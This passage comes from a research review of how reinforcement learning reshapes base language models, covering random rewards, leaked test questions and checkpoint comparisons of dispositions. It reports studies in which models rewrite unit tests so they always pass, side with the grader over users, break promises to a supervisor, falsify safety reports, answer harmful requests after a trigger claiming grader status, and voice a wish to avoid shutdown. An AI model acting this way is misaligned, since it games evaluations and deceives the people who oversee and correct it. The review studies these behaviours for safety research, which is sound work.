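| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Raising the starting probability was enough to make RL work for every model, and a larger size did not make up for a low starting probability. After RL, the smallest model with a raised probability produced the quotation 92.5% of the time, while the unmodified 8-billion-parameter model never produced it.

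Partial credit helped when success was rare. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% with a reward for coming close to the quotation, compared with 10.0% without it. The effect was larger on a 2025 competition problem about counting the pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts before RL and in 10.2% after RL with a reward for the right answer alone. When a larger model also gave credit for five intermediate steps, the rate after RL was 92.2%.

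Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. But the base model had already solved this problem in 5 of 128 attempts, and every model that started at zero stayed at zero, even with partial credit. On the competition problem, the suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6, which is the reward for answering 118 (the correct answer, 117, with one pair counted twice). The researchers also trained and tested on the same problem, so the result is weak evidence about mathematical ability in general.

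### Starting RL during pretraining

Researchers can also vary the base model by starting RL from successive checkpoints of one pretraining run, which keeps the model's design and size fixed. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematics. From each checkpoint they ran RL, SFT, and SFT followed by RL, each until it stopped improving. They gave the original checkpoints eight worked examples in the prompt, which makes the baseline strong.

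RL already helped after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, raising accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school math problems from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did as well as SFT followed by RL and had a higher pass@1 than SFT alone. This SFT used one solution per problem, whereas SFT on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, gave better coverage than RL.

Results from the early checkpoints depended heavily on the random seed. According to *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), a post about an earlier version of the study, the team ran four seeds on these checkpoints and reported the best. At 4 billion tokens, a good run and a bad run earned almost the same reward in training, but the bad run barely improved on the test and its pass@32 fell. RL can therefore work at that stage, but someone who ran only one seed might easily have concluded that it can't.

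On the harder MATH problems, RL alone improved the model but did not match SFT. To close this gap, Bansal and colleagues pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens, and a 1-billion-parameter model with 10 billion extra tokens of mathematics and reasoning. The larger model scored higher before and after RL, but did not gain more from it. The extra data substantially increased the gain from RL, which then matched SFT.

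Adding data also took less compute than enlarging the model. It raised pretraining compute by 20%, while the larger model took four times as much. But the extra text was unusually close to the test, because it included over a billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems. The larger model was also trained on less text for its size. By the common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the small model got 2.5 times the recommended amount and the large one less than two thirds of it. The experiment therefore shows that well-chosen data can matter more than size, but it doesn't rule out an effect of size.

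Bansal and colleagues also argue that sharpening largely results from the SFT that usually comes before RL. On GSM8K, RL from a base checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after SFT raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. This doesn't easily fit Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests, in which RL started directly from base models and the base models still overtook the RL-trained ones as the number of attempts grew. Those base models may have seen many worked solutions in pretraining, which could have had a similar effect to SFT. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, while base models in other studies often caught up only after hundreds.

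*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran RL on released checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on average after 34 billion tokens of pretraining, but from 2.5% to 82% at the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens. Bansal and colleagues' much smaller model benefited from RL after 4 billion tokens, perhaps because far more of its text was mathematics. The comparison is rough, because the tests differ and the smaller model's result comes from the best of four seeds.

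A base model's score before RL does not fully predict its gain. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards. But two OLMo checkpoints started at 3.5%, and their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Whether a checkpoint was ready for RL also depended on the task. RL brought the OLMo checkpoint at 462 billion tokens to 97.5% on questions about invented facts but only 8.5% on arithmetic.

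### Random and wrong rewards

The largest reported differences between model families come from runs with useless rewards. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 about three quarters as much as correct ones, though Chandak and colleagues considered the starting score too low. Shao and colleagues also gained 24.1 points by rewarding only answers that matched a common wrong answer, and 13.8 by rewarding any boxed answer. When they applied the same recipe to eight other models, general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers.

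Shao and colleagues trace part of the difference to a behavior learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves problems by writing Python code and then writing what the code would print, although it can't run code. The table shows how often four models did this on MATH-500 before RL, how accurate they were with and without code, and how their scores changed when the researchers made every answer begin with a sentence saying it would use Python.

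| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Effect of forcing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 points |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 points |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | none | 36.8% | −21.6 points |

(The paper also prints 35.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B without code, but only 28.0% fits its overall score.)

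RL shifted two related models in opposite directions, one toward solving problems with code and the other toward solving them in words. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code to 95.6%. Averaged across the different rewards, 58% of that model's performance gain came from problems on which it switched from words to code. For Qwen2.5-7B, 94% of the gain came from problems on which it switched from code to words. Someone who had studied only one of these models might have concluded that RL generally teaches models to use code, or that it generally teaches them to avoid it.

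Experiments support the explanation but show that it is incomplete. When Shao and colleagues gave no reward to answers containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500. OLMo2-7B-SFT had got worse with both rewards, but under the same rule it gained 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the wrong-answer reward.

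It is less clear why random rewards strengthen any habit, since they push each output up or down by chance and the pushes average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping rule. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, often 20%, rewards that would raise it further have no effect, and the same applies to falls. Tokens past either limit therefore tend to move back. But a token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so the rule can only push it up. As a result, tokens that were already highly probable become more so.

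When Shao and colleagues switched the rule off, they no longer saw a reliable gain within 650 steps, although some runs improved by chance. They left the mechanism open in their original paper but attribute the gain to clipping in their 2026 revision. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive a limit on how strongly clipping can bias the updates and conclude that the bias is too weak to teach the model anything useful. They argue that clipping mainly makes outputs less varied, which does not by itself improve accuracy.

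### Leaked test questions

Another explanation is that Qwen models had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often they completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
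| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is strong evidence that the older tests had leaked into Qwen's training data, but it doesn't prove that random rewards work by getting the model to recall memorised answers.

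To test that, Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated calculations with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards raised its score steadily, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer calculations, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from leaked questions, not from Qwen's strength in mathematics.

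That conclusion is too strong, because the new problems were also of a different kind. A habit that helps with competition problems may not help with long decimal arithmetic. The two rewards also differed in more than accuracy, since the reward for correct answers gave partial credit for close ones, while the random reward was a coin toss.

The yearly AIME competition provides a better test because its problems are new but of the same kind. In Shao and colleagues' runs, rewards for format, wrong answers and random outputs each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME 2024 score by about 10 points. On AIME 2025, written after the model's training data ended, rewards other than those for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This fits the leakage explanation, but each test has only 30 problems, so 10 points is about three problems.

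*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a similar difference between families in newer models. Training with wrong rewards greatly improved Qwen3-8B but not Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B. The paper treats this improvement as evidence of leaked tests, which is circular if leakage is also meant to explain the improvement. Its direct test of memorisation, in which models completed partial questions, found weaker signs in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

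### Gains without leaked questions

Later work shows that leaked questions can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model. Some of their models had learned from a stronger model's outputs, so a Llama model in their study may have been trained very differently from one in another study. Chen and colleagues suggest that random rewards do less harm to accurate models, which produce fewer wrong answers for the rewards to reinforce by accident.

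Mao and colleagues tested this by separating the model that generates the rollouts from the model that learns from them. They took one OLMo checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. Both learned from the same rollouts with the same random rewards, including the accidental rewards for wrong answers. The table shows average gains over 16 runs.

| Checkpoint that wrote the rollouts | Gain of the pretraining checkpoint | Gain of the midtraining checkpoint |
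|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| Midtraining | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the state of the learner matters as well as the quality of the rollouts. But the two learners started at different success rates, 13.5% for the midtraining checkpoint and 2.5% for the other. Their odds of success rose by factors of 2.4 and 2.2 respectively with the midtraining checkpoint's rollouts, and by 1.4 and 1.2 with the other checkpoint's rollouts. Most of the interaction between learner and rollouts in percentage points therefore disappears when measured in odds.

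In another experiment with random rewards, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions in the training prompts with random tokens but kept the instruction to show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. A checkpoint from later in midtraining started at 20.5% on real problems and reached 68.5% in its best run. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model never saw a real problem in training, so it probably learned to follow the instruction more reliably, not to do better arithmetic. They accept that the gain may reflect only a better way of producing answers.

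These gains were also irregular. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and exceeded 10 points at only three. In the best case, four of eight runs reached 59% or more. Several of the study's main figures show the best run, but picking it requires the right answers, which random rewards were meant to avoid using. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes the cause of the gains as unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

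### Using random rewards as a control

A run with random rewards is a useful baseline, even though there is no agreed explanation for why such rewards can raise scores. Subtracting its gain from the gain with real rewards estimates how much the information in the reward added. The difference is 7.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. For OLMo-2-7B at the end of pretraining, it is 75.2 points on new arithmetic problems, because random rewards raised the score by only 4.3 points.

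Subtracting the accuracy change under random rewards from the change under real rewards is misleading when random rewards lower accuracy. They lowered it by about 54 points in Clay and colleagues' OLMo 3 run and by about 20 in Chaudhry's. Subtracting such a loss adds it to the real reward's apparent benefit, even though the starting model had no such loss. The real-reward run therefore needs to be compared with both the random-reward run and the starting model.

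The control also has to use the real run's prompts. Clay and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on 10,000 varied user prompts instead of 100 mathematics problems. The model hardly improved on MATH and got worse on AMC. Training an OLMo 3 model on 100 mathematics problems mainly damaged its mathematics, while training it on 10,000 mixed prompts made its mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following collapse after about 400 steps. The smaller set was both narrower and more repetitive, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

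### Model size

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. Even within one family, developers may train them on different amounts of text, tune the learning rate separately for each, or train the smaller models on outputs from the larger ones.

Within a model family, larger models sometimes gain more from RL and sometimes less. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) trained six models from three families with RL to answer factual questions. In the Qwen3 family, the average gain rose with size, from 4.6 to 5.3 and then 11.3 points. In the Llama family, it fell from 7.4 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 4.8 for the 8-billion-parameter one. In Shao and colleagues' runs, smaller models tended to benefit less from random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to improve only after 100 steps and gained just 4.9 points on AMC. Shao and colleagues suggest that larger models retain more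 from pretraining that RL can bring out.

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need models of different sizes that were trained alike, such as Bansal and colleagues' two models or the chess models that Shen and colleagues trained at four sizes. They still have to choose what to hold constant. If every model trains on the same text, the larger ones are less fully trained for their size, as Bansal and colleagues' larger model was. Keeping the number of tokens per parameter the same means that larger models train on more text, which may include more examples of the skill that RL will reward. Training models both ways would show whether the effect of size depends on this choice.

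## Do these comparisons work for goals and dispositions?

Most of the comparisons so far test whether a model can do something. Researchers can also compare checkpoints to study a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way when the situation allows it, such as lying to finish a task or siding with the grader against the user. They can use the same comparison arms, but they have to measure something other than coverage, and they may struggle to test the base model at all.

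### Rates instead of coverage

If a base model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, it can produce one, but a single lie in 1,000 attempts shows very little about its dispositions, because random sampling eventually produces almost any behaviour. Coverage can also hide important differences in reliability. A model that breaks a promise in 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of breaking it at least once in 64 attempts, and a model that breaks it in 87% of attempts is practically certain to. Their pass@64 is therefore almost the same.

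The rate in single attempts is a better measure, but it doesn't show what the behaviour depends on. One model may report honestly whatever the reward, while another does so only because it expects the grader to reward honesty. Their rates will be the same as long as the grader rewards honesty. To tell them apart, researchers have to test the models in situations where the two explanations predict different actions, and measure how much the rate changes. They can then repeat the test on checkpoints from the RL run to see whether that change grows during training.

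*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) measured dispositions while varying both model size and the number of steps of RL from human feedback. Larger models repeated a user's stated views more often, but the rate was similar at every number of RL steps, including zero. Someone who had tested only the finished models might have attributed to RL a tendency that came from pretraining. More RL did strengthen other traits, such as a stated desire to avoid being shut down.

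### Getting a base model to act as an agent

Researchers can test a base model's views with a multiple-choice question, because they only need to compare the probabilities it assigns to the options. Testing the model is much harder when the task requires it to read files, call tools and report to a supervisor, because it may write the supervisor's replies itself or never call a tool. If it never reaches the point where it could break a promise, a rate of zero broken promises is not evidence about its disposition.

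Worked examples in the prompt or light SFT on agent transcripts can solve this, but both are treatments themselves, because they demonstrate how an assistant behaves as well as how to call a tool. Even a small amount of such training can change a disposition. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, and that further fine-tuning on 200 harmless samples removed the effect completely.

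Fine-tuning on a few hundred agent transcripts might therefore erase or create the trait a study is trying to measure. The cleanest solution is to start the RL run from the same lightly fine-tuned model that serves as the baseline, so that both have had the same fine-tuning. This isn't possible for a run that is already finished.

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

The o3 study by Højmark and colleagues is the most detailed test of a disposition along a production RL run. It uses pairs of opposite beliefs because a single belief gave ambiguous results. In early trials, the team trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents in which EU law favoured a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership supported EU law and adopted the style. A model that learns what the grader likes might likewise infer that users want the same thing.

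The researchers therefore gave two authorities opposite preferences. One copy of a checkpoint trained on documents in which the grader prefers style *f* and users prefer the alternative, and a second copy trained on the reverse. If *R* is the rate at which a copy writes in style *f*, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader prefers the alternative})$$

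where logit *R* is the logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*), the odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Using odds prevents a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% from hiding a change.

The three styles were choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which was a control that should matter little. Six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions make 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint, or 144 for the four checkpoints. Each copy trained on about 9,200 invented documents, which described what the authorities prefer but never how a model responds.

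Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints for all three pairs that included the grader, each with a posterior probability of 1.000. For the pairs without the grader, the probabilities of a rise were 0.623, 0.835 and 0.980. The last is for users and EU law, so the balance between them probably shifted too, but by much less. The trend was clear on short Python tasks, but on a set of ordinary programming exercises the probabilities were only 0.598 to 0.806.

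In the honesty experiment, the model needed administrator rights to finish a coding task, and could get them only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain tool. The documents described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, in which one rewarded task completion and the other rewarded honesty. The late checkpoint's promise-breaking rates were 87% and 9%, a 68-fold difference in odds. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, about a twofold difference in odds. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify safety reports, showed the same pattern.

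The raw rates would have been much weaker evidence. Before training on any documents, the early checkpoint broke the promise far more than 40% of the time, and the late checkpoint did so close to 87% of the time. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, and Højmark and colleagues suggest this may be because they drew attention to honesty in general. The fine-tuning that reveals the disposition therefore also changes it, so only the difference between the two copies is informative.

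The main rival explanation is that later checkpoints recall the documents more often, and they do. The share of outputs that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11% among those with the longest reasoning on the ten tests with an ethical conflict. To control for this, the researchers kept only outputs that recalled an authority's preference correctly, and the probability of a rise stayed at 0.997 or higher for the pairs with the grader. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs on each of the ten tests, so the comparison uses a small and unusual part of its behaviour.

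The method found known preferences in most cases. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and the leadership. The method identified the right authority on almost every test, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four. Each setting had only one fine-tuning run, so the posterior probabilities don't account for differences between runs. Five repeats of one setting, with a smaller model and an earlier recipe, stayed within 6 points of one another, but their training documents largely overlapped.

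### What the o3 study leaves open

| Comparison arm | Used for o3? | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Early and late checkpoints | Yes, four from one run | Does the disposition change during the run? |
| Authority pairs without the grader | Yes | Is the change specific to the grader? |
| Sampling and best-of-n from the base model | No | Did the base model's successful outputs already show it? |
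| SFT or RFT on the same tasks | No | Would imitating successful outputs have the same effect? |
| Continued pretraining | No | Would more text, including text about AI training, have the same effect? |
| RL on the same tasks with another reward | No | Does the change depend on what the reward favoured? |
| The same recipe on other base models | No | Would it happen to a different model? |

The four checkpoints differ only in how far through the run they are, so something in the run very probably caused the change, but it is less clear what. The reward may have favoured outputs that tracked the grader, or long practice on tasks with visible tests may have made graders a more familiar idea, regardless of what was rewarded. The earliest checkpoint had already had some RL, so its 16-point gap could come from pretraining or from the first part of the run.

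Other experiments by Højmark and colleagues partly fill the last row. They tested gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open model, before and after RL on coding tasks that the models could pass by editing the tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had done the training. For one coding style on short tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. RL on tasks that reward cheating can therefore increase reward-seeking in more than one model, though by very different amounts. The experiments had no control run in which either model trained on the same tasks with the tests protected from editing.

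### Changing only the reward

A control run with a different reward can separate the effects of what the reward favours from the effects of RL in general. Wang and colleagues did this with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They ran RL on requests for code and for health, legal and car-repair advice, with a grader rewarding accurate answers in some runs and inaccurate answers in others. They then asked the trained models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

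Models rewarded for inaccurate answers became increasingly misaligned during training. In their reasoning, they also mentioned alternative personas, such as a "bad boy", far more often than models rewarded for accuracy. Since the starting model and prompts were the same, the reward must have caused the difference. The size of the effect is less certain. Late checkpoints also became incoherent, so the researchers reported the last sufficiently coherent checkpoint from each run, which means the runs they compared could differ in length.

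The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. Wang and colleagues saw no such difference when they fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on wrong answers, and suggest that the starting model matters more when training uses the model's own outputs. That is plausible, but the RL and SFT experiments used different models. The SFT results do show that RL isn't necessary for this kind of misalignment. In a separate experiment, learning to hack the reward on real coding tasks didn't cause broad misalignment, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight.

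Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used a more realistic control than rewarding wrong answers. They first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution whose rules included being honest and never gaming an evaluation. One version learned that the rules apply because the constitution assigns them, and another that they follow from American interests. They then gave both versions 50 steps of RL on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. As a control, they instead gave a copy of each version 50 steps of standard coding RL, in which it couldn't pass by editing the tests.

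The table shows how often the models cheated on programming tasks that no honest solution can pass, and how often they lied on MASK, a test of honesty.

| Measure and version | Before coding RL | After standard coding RL | After reward-hacking RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, assigned rules | 0.5% | 0.5% | 52% |
| Cheating, rules based on American interests | below 6.4% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Lying, assigned rules | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
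| Lying, rules based on American interests | 18.2% | 22.7% | 20.0% |

For the version with assigned rules, comparison with the control, standard coding RL, leaves little doubt that rewarding cheating caused the cheating. Lying also rose in this version, from 18.6% to 29.4% after reward-hacking RL, but standard coding RL produced 61% of that rise, which suggests that most of it was not a side effect of learning to cheat. In the other version, standard coding RL increased lying more than reward-hacking RL did. It also weakened a rule unrelated to coding. Before coding RL, both versions almost always chose an American company over a foreign one, as their constitution required. After standard coding RL, they did so 59.5% and 77.0% of the time.

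The control is weak because each version had only one standard run, and because these runs used different coding tasks from the reward-hacking runs, so the prompts changed along with the reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small instruction-tuned models, keeping the programming problems the same and changing only whether the model could rewrite the function that tested its code.

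Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps of RL, so the tendency was there at the start. Most attempts failed because the models wrote new tests that their own solutions couldn't pass. After about ten steps they mostly went back to solving the problems, and after about 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with code that always passed. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds. Comparing checkpoints at steps 0 and 20 would suggest that RL reduces test-rewriting, while comparing steps 20 and 50 would suggest that RL increases it.

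### How an unrewarded trait spreads

The rise in lying after standard coding RL is an example of a trait that grows although the reward doesn't target it. The Price equation describes such changes through ω, the factor by which an update multiplies each output's probability. The full version that Soubki and colleagues derive has a second term:

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

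The first term is selection, the shift of probability towards outputs with more or less of the trait. The second is transmission, the change in the trait score *s* of the same output after the update. Transmission is zero for behaviour, because a broken promise gets the same score whichever checkpoint wrote it. For a trait inside the network, transmission can be nonzero, because the same text can produce different activity after an update.

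In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, models learned to follow wrong hints only if their training hints had been right at least half the time. After training, wrong hints had almost no effect on models whose hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time, or on models trained without hints. The questions had four options, so following a hint that is right 25% of the time earns no more reward than guessing. The sum of the covariances over the run matched the measured change to within 3.3 points.

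The team also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model over 20 RL steps on school mathematics. Features that correlated positively with reward before training generally became stronger, and those that correlated negatively became weaker. Most of this change happened within the first three to five steps, while accuracy kept rising. The starting correlation therefore indicated the direction of the change but not its size.

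The equation can't identify RL as the cause, because it holds for any training that changes output probabilities, including SFT and continued pretraining. It also doesn't forecast changes, as Soubki and colleagues point out. Calculating ω requires the updated model, so the equation can explain a change only after it has happened.

### Predicting the change from the base model

Best-of-n might provide a forecast, although this is an inference from the equation and none of these studies tested it. It replaces the unknown ω with the effect of selecting for reward among the base model's outputs. Suppose the base model passes a coding task in 20% of attempts, and its reasoning mentions the grader in 50% of the passing attempts and 10% of the failing ones, or 18% overall. Best-of-16 passes 97% of the time and mentions the grader 49% of the time. If an RL checkpoint with the same pass rate mentions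 the grader 80% of the time, selection on this task explains 31 points of the 62-point increase over the base model.

Selection alone could not raise the rate above 50% in this example, because it leaves the mix of passing outputs unchanged, but real RL can change that mix. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before RL shapes the result, shows this in a toy model with a few possible actions. Each action's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. When two actions earn the same reward, the one that was more common at the start gets larger updates, and its lead keeps growing.

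The effect can be large. Suppose two equally good actions start at 10% and 5%, and a useless one at 85%. Under Geodesic's equation, when the total success rate reaches 95%, the first action has risen to about 86% and the second to only 9%. Best-of-n would have kept their ratio at two to one, at about 63% and 32%. When the updates use small samples, chance can also determine which action becomes dominant, so runs from the same starting model can end with different dispositions. Geodesic stresses that the toy model does not prove that language models behave this way.

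A forecast from the base model also fails if the trait is too rare to appear in the samples. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to answer harmful requests only when the user began with a paragraph claiming to be one of its graders. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to 313 test requests, with or without that paragraph. After 150 steps, it answered 96% of them harmfully with the paragraph and under 1% without. The reward gave partial credit, and training included borderline requests with the same opening, so the model probably had easier steps to learn from. A forecast based on how often the starting model answered harmfully would still have predicted no change.

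### Dispositions set before RL

If the starting point matters this much, text that shapes a model's disposition before RL might determine the outcome. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested one version of this idea by training some models on synthetic documents about AIs that behave well and others on documents about AIs that behave badly. The first group later chose the aligned action in about 75% of multiple-choice scenarios, and the second in about 60%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) examined whether such effects survive RL.

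The team took a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about misbehaving ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training. The copies ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. Their average scores didn't differ significantly on tests in which they acted as agents.

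On the chat tests, both copies with extra documents did as well as or better than the copy without them. Oddly, the copy trained on bad examples did better on one test than the copy trained on good examples. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment matters more than which behaviour the documents describe. A copy trained on the same amount of unrelated text would help to test this, since the copy without extra documents also had less training overall. The experiment covers only one kind of document and 340 million tokens, so it is weak evidence against the general idea of shaping dispositions before RL.

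Khursheed and colleagues' models, which had learned their rules through documents, SFT and RL, kept more of their starting disposition. The team rewarded them for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-20b without the constitution. After 120 steps, the rates were 85–91% for the models and 92% for gpt-oss-20b. The earlier training slowed the change but didn't prevent it, and stopping at step 60 would have made the protection look stronger than it was. A version trained without the rule against causing harm changed about as slowly, so the rule itself doesn't explain the delay.

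Models with nearly equal rates could still differ in their reasoning. At step 120, 92% of the harmful answers from the models with a constitution followed reasoning that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% of those from gpt-oss-20b. The models with a constitution also kept some effects of their training outside the rewarded behaviour. After the same reward-hacking RL, they gamed the stated grading rule on a set of mostly written tasks about half as often as gpt-oss-20b.

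Geodesic's toy model offers a possible explanation. In one version, two patterns of reasoning succeed equally often in training but lead to different actions elsewhere. Runs that start with different mixtures of the two have identical success curves but behave differently in new situations. If this happens in language models, checkpoints that match on every training task could still have different dispositions, and only tests outside those tasks would reveal the difference.

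The variety of the training tasks may matter as well as the starting point. *Physics of RL*, an essay, uses another toy model, in which rollouts succeed either through habits specific to one task or through reasoning about what the grader rewards. On a single task, the habit can improve quickly enough to outcompete the reasoning. Training on many different tasks reinforces each habit mostly on its own task, but can reinforce reasoning about the grader on all of them. The model predicts that more varied RL favours reward-seeking, and that enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability of reward-seeking.

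The prediction assumes that reasoning about the grader gives better results on average at the start, and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as the habits do. Nobody has measured either of these in a production run. A direct test would be to start several RL runs from the same model, give each the same number of rollouts, and vary only how many kinds of task those rollouts cover.

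## How are the comparisons combined in one checkpoint study?

None of the studies described so far ran every comparison arm on the same disposition. The following example does so with invented numbers, to show what each arm would add and how different results would change the conclusion.

### A worked example

Suppose that a team trains a base model with GRPO on coding tasks. The reward is 1 if the code works and 0 if it doesn't. The team then tests the model on 400 new tasks, in which the user asks for one coding style and a note says that the grader prefers another. The outcome is the share of answers in the grader's style. The checker ignores style, so the reward never directly favours siding with the grader. (Højmark and colleagues taught models such preferences by fine-tuning, because a capable model may recognise a stated preference as a test.)

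Every arm gets the same worked examples in its prompt, so that the base model also writes usable code. The matched RFT arm trains the model only on its own successful outputs, sampled anew at every step, and uses the same prompts, checker and total compute as RL. The team uses best-of-16 because it passes as many tasks as the RL model.

| Arm (invented numbers) | Tasks passed | Sides with the grader |
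|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 12% |
| Continued pretraining at matched compute | 22% | 14% |
| Best-of-16 by the training reward | 97% | 21% |
| Matched RFT | 70% | 30% |
| RL | 97% | 48% |

RL exceeds the base model by 36 points, which estimates the combined effect of everything in the run, including the prompts, the updates and the reward. It exceeds continued pretraining by 34 points, which is the effect of spending the compute on RL instead of on more text. Continued pretraining is only 2 points above the base model, so extra compute alone explains very little of the gain here.

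Best-of-16 programs follow the grader 9 points more often than the base model's because the base model's working programs do so more often than its failing ones. If all the tasks are equally hard, the rates are about 21% for working programs and 10% for failing ones. The RL model passes as many tasks as best-of-16, but its programs follow the grader 27 points more often, so RL must have changed which working programs the model writes, which selection can't do.

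RL exceeds RFT by 18 points, an estimate of what GRPO adds by learning from failures and weighting prompts differently. RFT exceeds best-of-16 by 9 points, although it passes fewer tasks. Training on successes must therefore have an effect that selecting them on each test task does not, such as carrying a habit from one task to another.

### Why the differences are not shares of a cause

The differences between successive scores in the table don't show how much each component contributed to the gain from 12 to 48. They are 2 points for continued pretraining, 7 for selection, 9 for imitation and 18 for RL, but they would add up to 36 whatever the intermediate scores were. The arms are also not stages of one process, since the RFT model never had the continued pretraining. Chaudhry splits GRPO's lead over one-round RFT in the same way and calls the split descriptive.

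Adding up each arm's gain over the base model doesn't work either. The 29-point total includes the effect of selection twice, because RFT also selects for working code.

The ingredients may also depend on one another. Suppose that the team varies two of them separately and gets these results:

| Samples (invented numbers) | Learning from successes only | Learning from successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
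| Drawn once from the base model | 24% | 26% |
| Drawn anew at every step | 30% | 48% |

Learning from failures adds 2 points with old samples and 18 with new ones. It therefore accounts for 8% of the 24-point rise if the team adds it first, or 75% if the team adds new samples first. Neither figure is the true share, because most of the rise requires both changes.

Shares also depend on the measurement scale. RFT produces half of RL's rise over the base model in percentage points, but 60% of it in log-odds. The team should therefore report each difference with the two arms it compares, and avoid statements such as "selection caused a quarter of the effect".

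### How different results would change the conclusion

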